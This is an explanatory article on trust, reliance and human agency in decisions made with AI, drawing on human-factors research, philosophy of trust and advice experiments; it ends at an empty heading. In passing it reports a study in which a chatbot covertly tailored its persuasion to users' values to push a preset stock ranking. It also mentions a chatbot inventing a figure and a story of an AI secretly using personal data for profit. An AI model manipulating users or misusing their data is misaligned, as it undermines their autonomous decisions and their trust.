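# Trust in AI, reliance on AI, and who makes the decision

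## What trust, reliance and agency mean

Trust, reliance and agency describe how people make decisions with the help of an AI system. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, reliance is what the person does with its output, and agency is the person's control over their own decisions. Much of this vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers needed it to study the use of autopilots and factory controllers. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now apply the same terms to AI, but sometimes mean different things by them.

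A freelance designer pastes a new client's contract into a chatbot and asks whether anything in it should worry her. The chatbot points out a clause on late payment and suggests new wording. If she thinks the chatbot is good at contracts and sends the client its wording, she trusts it and relies on it. If she thinks it is good at contracts but signs the original because she has no time to negotiate, she trusts it without relying on it. If she suspects that chatbots are prone to errors in legal text but sends the new wording anyway, because a lawyer would cost more than the job pays, she relies on it without trusting it. If she thinks poorly of the chatbot and ignores its reply, she does neither.

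People can rely on a system without trusting it. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge with access to COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its estimate, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student had asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only late in the exchange that it had made up a key figure. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first ..." and the error did not make him more cautious.

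A survey that finds low trust in AI therefore does not show that AI has little influence on people's decisions, and heavy use does not show that users believe what they read.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a definition of trust that AI researchers often adopt. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The "agent" may be a person or a machine. The designer fits every part of this definition. Her goal is to get paid, she is uncertain because she cannot judge the legal wording herself, and she is vulnerable because a bad clause could cost her money. If she had pasted in a stranger's contract out of curiosity, trust would hardly be involved, because she would have little to lose.

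Some writers define trust as a willingness to act. The most popular definition when Lee and See wrote, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, was the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others go further and count the risky behaviour itself as trust. Lee and See objected that this mixes trust up with the other things that lead people to act, such as their workload or their confidence in their own skill. They instead borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The designer has read that chatbots do well in law exams (a belief), feels confident in the chatbot (trust), plans to use the new wording (an intention) and sends it (reliance).

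People can trust an automated system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, and others for whom switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. This is why they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

Lee and See call a person's trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, but researchers who run experiments on AI usually use "trust" in Lee and See's sense.

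### Reliance as behaviour

In the 2025 lecture *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao calls reliance "an observable action (in contrast to trust)", in which a person chooses to adopt an AI output. An onlooker who knew nothing about the designer's opinion of chatbots could still record that she sent the chatbot's wording to her client. Human-factors researchers often call the same behaviour dependence. For example, Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, describe trust as a cognitive attitude and dependence as a behavioural measure. Unlike in everyday speech, "dependence" here does not imply that a person cannot manage without the machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overdependence" for a long-term habit of handing over thinking that one could do oneself.

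Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the output. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also recall paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. The crew's mistake was overreliance, which means accepting output that is wrong. The mill operators' mistake was underreliance: rejecting output that is right when one's own answer is wrong. (Older work on automation has "misuse" and "disuse" for these.) Liao sets out the possibilities in a grid:

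| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

But appropriate reliance takes more than a good score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition under which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose the chatbot reads nine out of ten clauses correctly. A designer who accepts all ten readings gets nine right, which may be better than she would have done alone, but she has not distinguished the correct readings from the incorrect one. Raees and Papangelis would say she is merely complying with the system.

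People also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim and colleagues, who treat overreliance as an action rather than a feeling, list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do.

The grid suits advice that has a right answer and that people either accept or reject. It suits chatbots less well. As Liao points out, a user may adopt part of a reply, edit it, or take only an idea from it. Whether a reply is good can also depend on who judges it. A job seeker wants a chatbot's cover letter to be persuasive, while the employer who receives it wants it to be accurate.

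### Agency as control of one's own decision

Agency is the least clearly defined of the three terms. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers from 32 years of human-computer interaction research. It found researchers using "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, for things as different as the feeling of having caused an event on a screen and an elderly person's ability to live independently, and few gave a definition. Bennett and colleagues suggest separating the experience of control from its material side, the influence a person actually has on a situation.

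*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far chatbots support their users' agency, defines agency as the capacity of people to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". That definition covers a whole life, so for a single decision it helps to narrow it to what the paper calls sourcehood, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. In this sense, a user has agency when she forms a judgement, can accept or reject the AI's output, and does so for reasons she has weighed. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a similar idea, self-governed action within a field of skill or expertise, which requires both competent judgement and values that are one's own.

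A person can agree with an AI and still exercise agency. If the designer reads the clause on late payment, remembers a client who once paid her four months late, and concludes that the chatbot's wording is right, she has decided for herself. Someone who rejects every suggestion on principle has not weighed any of them. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, credited participants with agency when they neither blindly followed nor ignored the AI.

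*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that when a chatbot produces something for a user to act on, keeping the final choice over whether to use it does not by itself establish control over the action. For example, a designer who sends every draft without reading it still has the final choice each time. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, treats the matter as one of authorship, meaning whether the decision is the user's own. It adds that a user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Asking users whether they are satisfied may therefore not show whether their decisions are their own.

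Psychologists have a separate term, sense of agency. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) defines it as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. Experimenters have mostly studied it with simple movements, such as pressing a button that produces a tone. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that they should also measure it earlier, as the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, because generative AI can shape a choice before the person acts.

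People can feel more or less in control than they are. Gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves than when someone else starts it, although this doesn't improve their chances. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites this as an example of exaggerated agency and also describes the reverse, in which people felt no instinctive agency over the results of commands they had given a computer. The usual worry about AI advice is that people overestimate their control. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's advice on moral questions, underestimated its influence, and believed that they had decided autonomously.

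### The standard advice experiment

Much of the evidence on trust and reliance comes from experiments modelled on the judge-advisor system, a set-up from psychological research on advice in which one person has to decide and another can only recommend. In these experiments, the advisor is an AI. The participant sees a question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and then the AI's suggestion. The participant gives a final answer, which may differ from the suggestion, and at some point rates how much they trust the AI, perhaps from 1 to 7. Researchers use the answers to measure reliance and the ratings to measure trust. Because the experimenter normally knows the right answers and can plant errors in the suggestions, they can also identify overreliance and underreliance.

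Many experimenters have participants answer alone before they see the AI's suggestion. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with successive steps. Without a first answer, Eckhardt and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether the AI had any part in a final answer that matches its suggestion, because the participant might have said "fracture" anyway. With a first answer on record, the experimenter can pick out the questions on which the person and the AI disagreed and count how often the person switched.

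How often people agree with an AI can differ greatly from how much it influences them. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between studies. It was greatest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended strongly to keep their first judgement.

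In a chatbot version of the experiment, reliance changed but trust did not. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 participants rank three pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. For half of the participants, it also tailored the framing of its arguments to their demographic details and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. In that half, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking were roughly twice as high.

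The stocks were similar enough that several rankings made sense, so moving towards the chatbot's ranking was neither a mistake nor an improvement. It was still a change in behaviour, but Rahman and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in how much participants trusted the chatbot's performance or morals, or in how correct, intelligent or likeable they thought it was. With 240 participants, the study could have missed a small difference. Participants did notice that the tailored arguments had influenced them more. Those whose first rankings were furthest from the chatbot's moved further towards it than the rest, even though they judged its advice less correct. They also had the most room to move.

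## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine, much as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask people how much they trust an AI, as experimenters do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, quote one critic who dismissed trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". These critics take their idea of trust from philosophical work on how people depend on one another, most of it older than chatbots, and it is narrower than the attitude that Lee and See defined.

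### Betrayal and disappointment

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), points out that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down. They were relying on his habits, whereas trusting him, in Baier's sense, would have meant relying on his good will towards them. People who trust someone give that person an opportunity to harm them and are confident that the person will not take it. This is why "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

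People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned the food. The customers may have to keep shopping there, and may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their good will. The owner of a shelf or a thermostat may be disappointed when it fails, but she only relied on it, because it has no good will. A patient trusts her doctor if she takes the tablets because she believes the doctor cares what happens to her. If she thinks the doctor is careful only for fear of a lawsuit, she is relying on that fear. A chatbot is harder to place because it may write that it wants to help, and the user may believe it. Baier allows that people can trust foolishly, so a user who thinks a chatbot wishes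 her well might really trust it, even if she is wrong about what it is.

Reliance on good will may not be enough for trust, however. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Holton: a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will but does not trust the victim. Holton (1994) tied trust to how a person is ready to react. Someone who trusts a friend relies on that friend and is ready to feel betrayed if the friend lets them down. People may get angry at a shelf or a thermostat, but few feel betrayed by one. A patient may well feel betrayed by a doctor who hid a mistake. Users differ in whether they are ready to feel betrayed by a chatbot. Under Holton's test, psychologists could therefore study part of the philosophical question, although a user who feels betrayed by a chatbot might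 be mistaken to feel that way.

Katherine Hawley argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, involves a belief about commitments. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell her example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to rely on them and be disappointed when he brings none, but they have no right to feel betrayed, because he never committed to feeding them. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A colleague who brings her own lunch does not distrust John, and by the same reasoning a user who ignores a chatbot need not distrust it.

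On this account, shelves and thermostats again can't be trusted, because they have made no commitments, but doctors can be, because their profession commits them to looking after patients. A chatbot can produce the words of a commitment, such as "I'll check every clause", but it is doubtful that this commits it to anything, because nobody could hold it to its word. The company that runs the chatbot can make commitments, but it may not have made that one.

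Later philosophers often simplified all this by defining trust as whatever leaves a person open to betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier also allowed for being let down, which is different from both betrayal and disappointment. A doctor who forgets to pass on a test result lets her patient down without betraying him. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that robots can disappoint people but cannot betray them, since betrayal requires the pursuit of self-interest and an intention to harm. The forgetful doctor was not pursuing her own interest or intending harm, yet her patient had trusted her. To show that nobody can trust a robot, one would therefore also have to show that a robot cannot let anyone down.

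### The case for reliance only

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a thief, has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle the house. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, relies on the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. It seems wrong to say that Stan trusts the homeowner in the way that Brendan trusts his doctor. Hatherley considers two explanations of the difference and thinks that, on either one, AI can be relied on but not trusted.

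One explanation is that trust requires the right motives. Baier requires good will, and the political scientist Russell Hardin requires the trusted person to take the truster's interests into account because they are the truster's interests. Hardin wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve him, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Hatherley argues that AI systems have no motives. The other explanation is that trust creates obligations. If a doctor misses a fatal illness through carelessness, the family can blame her. If an AI misses it, they would blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

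*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by breaking trust into parts. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, thinks them competent, is vulnerable if they fail, may feel betrayed if they do, and believes that they act from good will or commitment. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions but argues that it fails the last two, because it doesn't care about anyone and nobody can hold it responsible.

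Some theorists hold a less demanding view of trust, which Ryan calls the rational account. On this view, trust is simply a prediction, based mainly on past behaviour, that someone will do what is expected of them. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan denies that such a prediction amounts to trust. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can predict that he will behave well, so the rational account implies that they trust him, which Ryan finds absurd.

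This part of the dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Lee and See define it only as an attitude that an agent will help, so someone who trusts a navigation system in their sense can agree with Ryan that the system has no good will. Ryan does not deny that people adopt a trusting attitude towards machines. He calls this misplaced trust, which implies that it exists, and researchers can measure a misplaced attitude as well as a sound one.

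The argument about responsibility does not depend on whether AI is called "trustworthy". Ryan worries that using the word treats an AI as something that could answer for its actions, and so draws attention away from the people who could. He imagines a manufacturer blaming a self-driving car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in its decision-making system. Some philosophers think that no one can fairly be held responsible for machines that learn and act in ways their makers did not foresee. Ryan replies that companies answer for other products that cause harm, and that it would be good if being held responsible made them more cautious. Neither Ryan nor Hatherley tested whether the word "trustworthy" leads people to blame manufacturers less.

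Hatherley's worry relates more closely to who makes the decision. If an AI becomes more accurate than doctors at diagnosis, doctors may have a duty to align their judgements with it. A patient would still see a doctor she trusts, but the judgement she depends on would come from a system that, in Hatherley's view, she can only rely on, not trust.

A related argument is that trust can change how the trusted party behaves. A friend who knows that someone is counting on him may try harder. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* observes that YouTube's algorithm will not give better recommendations just because a viewer trusts it. The argument works less well for chatbots, whose replies depend on what users tell them. A designer who tells a chatbot that she has no lawyer and will send whatever wording it gives her may receive a more cautious reply than one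 who asks out of curiosity. Ryan would presumably answer that the system has processed her message without being moved by it.

### Functions, makers and reliability scores

Kelp and Simion argue that AI can be trustworthy without good will. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and anything with a function has obligations of a sort. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should beat. Likewise, an AI built to detect tumours should detect them, and the more strongly it is disposed to do so in the way its designers intended, the more trustworthy it is. Their account also offers a reply about betrayal. If betrayal differs from disappointment because it involves an expectation about what someone *should* do, as the sandwich case suggests, then people can have such expectations of an AI.

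Two critics of the account, Carter and Nyrup, pointed out that it would count YouTube's recommender as highly trustworthy even if it spread conspiracy theories, as long as it perfectly performed its function of keeping people watching. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is no part of its function. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't much help a viewer who wants to know whether to believe a video. The account also applies to thermostats. A thermostat should switch the heating on when the room gets cold, and an owner can fault it for failing, but blaming it would be silly. A function sets a standard of performance but doesn't give us anyone to hold responsible, so Hatherley's point about obligation still stands.

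Another reply is that people who trust an AI are really trusting those behind it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this trust in a derived sense, and includes trust in a system's developers and in the experts who test it. Ryan does not object to this. In his example, eBay's customers trust the company to protect them from fraud and rely on its algorithms to show them related products. But Hawley herself doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett's *Trusting groups* defends trust in groups by basing it on a favourable view of their commitments and their capacity to act on them. On that view, a user who trusts a chatbot through its maker needs some idea of what the maker has committed to.

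Dorsch and Deroy argue that AI does not need to be trustworthy in any moral sense, and that communicating its reliability is enough. A radiologist who knows how often a system misses fractures can decide how much weight to give its output without wondering whether it means well. Kelp and Simion object that people may be unwilling to rely on an AI they do not trust, even one that diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do. That is a prediction about behaviour, and people do sometimes rely on systems they distrust, like the judge who dislikes COMPAS but uses its estimate. However, a radiologist who knows how often the system is wrong still does not know whether it is wrong about the scan in front of her.

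### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust things that don't have minds. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* explains this view through Nguyen's example of a rock climber, who trusts her rope without thinking that it has good intentions. She relies on it without asking herself whether it will hold. For Nguyen, trusting something means having an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber who doubts her rope but has no other way down relies on it without trusting it.

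On this account, people can trust all four of the earlier examples. The owner trusts the shelf if she puts the vase on it without a thought, and she trusts the thermostat if she goes away for the winter without asking a neighbour to check on the house. A patient trusts her doctor if she takes the tablets without looking them up. A user trusts a chatbot if she has stopped wondering whether its answers are right. Nguyen can also explain why people sometimes feel betrayed by objects. They had made the object so much a part of their lives that they no longer considered that it might fail.

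Nguyen's account gives strange results in other cases. It implies that Stan the thief trusts the homeowner if he never questions that she will leave at nine. It also implies that a patient who looks up every prescription doesn't trust her doctor, even if she is certain of the doctor's good will. These results are less damaging if the attitude Nguyen describes is one form of trust among several, and Baier's reliance on good will is another.

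The Prindle Institute doubts that the account fits chatbots. A rope does the same thing each time, but people consult a chatbot, as they would a human informant, because they don't know what it will say. This gives users a reason to keep questioning chatbots, but it doesn't show that they do. People also stop questioning human informants, including ones who turn out to be wrong.

Ferrario's proposal is similar, but treats trust as a matter of degree. He makes trust a property of reliance rather than an extra ingredient added to it. Roughly, a person trusts an AI more the less she monitors it, or the more confident she is in its reliability. A radiologist who re-reads one in twenty of the scans an AI has read trusts it more than one who re-reads them all. Any reliance therefore involves some trust, so the judge who dislikes COMPAS would have very little trust in it rather than none. Ferrario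 also wants the reliance to be appropriate and the level of trust to reflect what the system can do.

The older debate also links trust to monitoring. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a common view among philosophers that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but can no longer be betrayed. A programmer who tests every line an assistant writes may think highly of it, but on this view she does not trust it.

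### Whether ordinary people draw the distinction

Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, in which participants judged whether sentences about trust made sense. Participants accepted "I trust the AI" as natural but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people see AI as the kind of thing that can have good intentions and be trusted. These judgments alone don't establish that, because the moon and the number five perform no service for anyone, and people readily say that they trust their car, as Kelp and Simion note. Comparing AI with a car or a door lock would be a harder test, because it would show whether "I trust the AI" sounds natural because people see AI as a social agent or only because they see it as a useful device.

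Dorsch and Deroy tested the effect of the two words in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025). They gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them to judge three short scenarios about AI in cars and fill in a questionnaire about accepting the technology. The label made no significant difference to how participants judged the scenarios, but it did affect their general attitudes. Those who had read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and gave it higher scores for human-like trust, particularly benevolence. This lends some support to Ryan's fear that the word encourages people to see good will in a machine, but the experiment does not show that anyone would hold a manufacturer less responsible.

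In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 participants to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers in a decision task after seeing its advice. Participants who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it had more experience, such as emotions and consciousness, took slightly less, if anything. This seems closer to reliance, which requires only a belief in the model's competence, than to the trust people place in friends, which might be expected to increase as they see more of a mind in the model.

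Feelings of betrayal seem to be uncommon too, at least in a small interview study. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) gave participants a story in which an AI reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen participants (54%) had mixed feelings, six thought the behaviour bad and six thought it good. Those who objected mostly worried about consent and how the AI was using the data. Five participants thought the user should have known better. None described it as a matter of loyalty. By Holton's test, most of them would not have trusted the AI to begin with, although people may react less strongly to a story than to finding out that it has happened to them.

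These studies suggest that people readily say they "trust" AI but mostly mean that they expect it to perform well. The evidence is limited, and none of the experiments asked people to choose between "trust" and "rely on" for the same AI in the same situation.

### What this means for measuring trust

People who rate a questionnaire item such as "The system is reliable" are predicting how the system will perform, and their answers may reveal little about whether they trust it in Nguyen's sense. A programmer can give an assistant the top score and still test every line it writes, because a single error would be expensive. Another can give it a middling score and paste in its code without reading it. The first programmer scores higher on trust, but on Nguyen's account only the second trusts the assistant.

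People may not be good judges of whether they have stopped questioning an AI. The medical student who said he had never trusted his chatbot was slow to notice its invented figure, so he may not have been questioning it as he read. Asking people about trust may also make them question the AI more, since rating it after every answer gives them a reason to think about whether it is right. To find out whether someone has stopped checking, a researcher would do better to watch whether they open a cited source, rerun a calculation or notice a planted error.

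A user who has stopped questioning a chatbot no longer weighs its individual answers, so she has less agency over what she does with them. Her decision to stop may still have been sensible. A climber inspects her rope on the ground so that she doesn't have to think about it on the rock face. Similarly, a designer might compare a chatbot's reading of 20 contracts with a lawyer's before she accepts its reading of the next one without checking. She has then controlled the policy of relying on the chatbot, even though she gives up control over the single contract. How much control she keeps depends on whether she would start checking again if something looked wrong or the next contract were of a different kind.

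How often people follow an AI's advice does not settle whether they trust it or only rely on it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. They distinguish people who are convinced by the model's reasons from people who defer to it without weighing those reasons, though both groups would give the same final answer.

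## How trust feeds into the decision to rely, and why the link is weak

The designer with the late-payment clause can send the chatbot's wording or write her own. Her choice depends on how good she thinks the chatbot is at contracts and how good she thinks she is. Another designer might trust the chatbot just as much but ignore its wording because she used to work in a law firm. Their answers on a trust questionnaire would be the same, even if only the first designer used the chatbot's wording.

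### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators weigh their trust in an automated system against their self-confidence, their estimate of how well they would do the task by hand. Operators tend to switch the automation on when their trust is higher than their self-confidence, and leave it off when it is lower. Patton (2023) reviews this work in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* and suggests that trust minus self-confidence predicts use better than either does alone.

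A simple version of the account treats both as probabilities. Suppose a user thinks the AI is right with probability *a* and that she is right with probability *s*, and relies on the AI whenever *a* is greater than *s*. She then reads some impressive test results, and her estimate of the AI rises from 0.6 to 0.8. What she does next depends on where she started:

| Her estimate of her own accuracy (*s*) | When she puts the AI at 0.6 | When she puts the AI at 0.8 |
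|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Decides alone | Decides alone |
| 0.7 | Decides alone | Relies on the AI |
| 0.5 | Relies on the AI | Relies on the AI |

Trust rises by the same amount in every row, but behaviour changes only in the middle row. If users' estimates of themselves were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, 40% of users would fall between 0.6 and 0.8 and start relying on the AI, while the other 60% would behave as before.

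Trust and reliance would therefore correlate imperfectly even if everyone followed the rule exactly. If *a* and *s* are independent and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the correlation between *a* and the choice to rely is about 0.58. Trust accounts for a third of the variation in who relies, self-confidence for another third, and their interaction for the rest.

Patton tested the account on about 150 undergraduates. They dispatched trucks on one half of a screen as the trucks filled with packages, while matching barcodes on the other half. An alert that was right for 13 trucks out of 15 could tell them when a truck was full. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on for the next round, and later they chose again. Participants who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those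 who chose it both times. Confidence in managing by hand differed across all three groups, and was lower the more often people chose the alert. The gap between trust and self-confidence also differed across all three groups. However, participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so some may have adjusted the ratings to fit those choices.

Patton found that participants who learned the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who learned it with the alert on. This result doesn't fit the account well, because Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that starting by hand makes operators more self-confident, which should make them use automation less.

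The rule also suggests that improving an AI may not change how much a user relies on it until its accuracy exceeds what she believes her own to be. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues that fits this. Participants predicted, with advice from an AI, whether people would want to see their dates again. Telling them that the AI was 60% or 70% accurate did not affect how often they followed its advice, but telling them it was 90% or 95% accurate did. This would make sense if most participants thought their own accuracy was above 70%.

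### When people overrate themselves

The comparison misleads people if either estimate is wrong. Suppose an AI predicts defaults correctly 75% of the time, and a loan officer is right 65% of the time but thinks she is right 85% of the time. She may know exactly how accurate the AI is and still reject advice that would have improved her decisions. More information about the AI won't help her, because she is wrong about her own accuracy.

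He and colleagues came to suspect this after testing a different explanation. People often follow an AI less than its accuracy warrants, and the researchers wondered whether the reason was that people didn't understand what a figure such as 75% meant. They gave 281 participants a loan prediction task in which each person decided alone, saw the advice of an AI with 75% accuracy, and decided again. For some participants, they explained the figure by analogy with something more familiar. Successful analogies had a limited effect on how much people said they trusted the AI and none on how they relied on it. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw analogies from several domains, and the explanations again did not lead to appropriate reliance.

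From this, He and colleagues infer that participants relied too little on the AI because they probably overrated their own skill. They offer this as an interpretation for others to test, so it is too early to say that overrating oneself causes underreliance. Participants may have had other reasons to reject the advice, such as wanting to make the decision themselves. Attitudes to AI were also relevant, since people with a stronger general tendency to trust automated systems trusted this one more and relied on it more.

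Older studies make the interpretation plausible. Patton cites 1995 work by Riley in which self-confidence influenced whether people used automation but poorly predicted how well they did the task. In a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues, people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use an automated planner than people who planned them well.

The loan officer who overrates herself keeps control of her decisions, but she prefers her own judgement because of a false belief, and her decisions are worse as a result.

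### Effort, stakes and freedom to refuse

People also care about how much work a decision takes. Let *V* be the value of getting the answer right and *c* the cost of the extra effort of working without the AI. Relying on the AI is then the better choice whenever *a* + *c*/*V* is greater than *s*. Suppose the designer thinks the chatbot has an 80% chance of getting the clause right and she has a 90% chance, but writing it herself would take £30 worth of her time. If a good clause is worth £200 to her, *c*/*V* is 0.15, and she should send the chatbot's wording even though she thinks her own would be more likely to be right. If the clause protects a fee of £3,000, *c*/*V* falls to 0.01 and she should write it herself.

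On this reasoning, raising the stakes should make people turn to whichever source they think is more accurate. They should rely less on the AI only if they think they are more accurate than it is.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, found that people relied less on AI advice when they were rewarded for right answers and penalised for wrong ones. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the researchers asked difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could decline to answer. With rewards and penalties, participants asked for the advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. Because all the advice was wrong, the experiments cannot show whether the incentives made people better at spotting bad advice or only more wary of all advice.

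Participants in these experiments could also trust neither source and say they didn't know, an option that the simple comparison leaves out. People without the AI sometimes said this, but people with it almost never did. Penalties for wrong answers made people with the AI say it more often, though still far less often than people without it. Participants with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

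Other findings on stakes conflict. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people were more open to AI advice when little was at stake. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts varied the stakes of an investment decision for 384 participants and found no effect on how much weight they gave to advice.

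Time pressure makes it harder to work without automation. Patton suggests that an operator with a very difficult task may be almost forced to use automation to keep up, whatever she thinks of it. The few studies of workload in Patton's review had mixed results. In one, a heavier load raised both trust and agreement with the system's alarms. In another, it changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less. In a third, people both looked at the automated task less and trusted it less, the opposite of what one would expect if trust were the reason they looked less.

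Some people have no real choice about whether to rely on AI. If a warehouse requires its drivers to follow the routes its software produces, all of them rely on the software, including those who think the routes are terrible. Differences in their trust cannot show up as differences in reliance, although they may show up as complaints.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Patton describes an influential 2015 scheme in which Hoff and Bashir distinguish three types of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in any context, and varies with factors such as age and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the risks and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system, such as how well it has performed, how predictable it is and what kinds of mistakes it has made.

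The designer might be suspicious of technology in general (low dispositional trust) and uneasy about using a chatbot for a contract with her biggest client (low situational trust), yet have used this chatbot for 30 contracts without finding a mistake (high learned trust). A survey question about whether she trusts "AI" will mostly measure her general suspicion. Her decision about the clause may depend more on her experience with the 30 contracts.

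Hoff and Bashir include self-confidence among the influences on situational trust, while Lee and Moray treat it as separate and weigh it against trust. The difference matters when researchers measure trust. People asked "Would you trust this system with this task?" may compare the system with themselves before they answer, whereas "Is this system accurate?" is only about the system. Answers to the first question should predict reliance better, because they already include part of the comparison.

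It is unclear how much the types of trust differ in practice. Patton's review includes a study of 35 participants in which dispositional and situational trust had almost the same correlation with how much people monitored the automation (-0.25 and -0.27).

Hoff and Bashir also expect a weaker relationship between trust and reliance when people have less freedom to decide and when they cannot judge how much a system is helping them. For example, an investor who follows a chatbot's recommendation may not find out for years whether it was any good. They add that effort, time limits, the available alternatives and even the operator's physical condition can change reliance without changing trust.

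### How weak the correlation is

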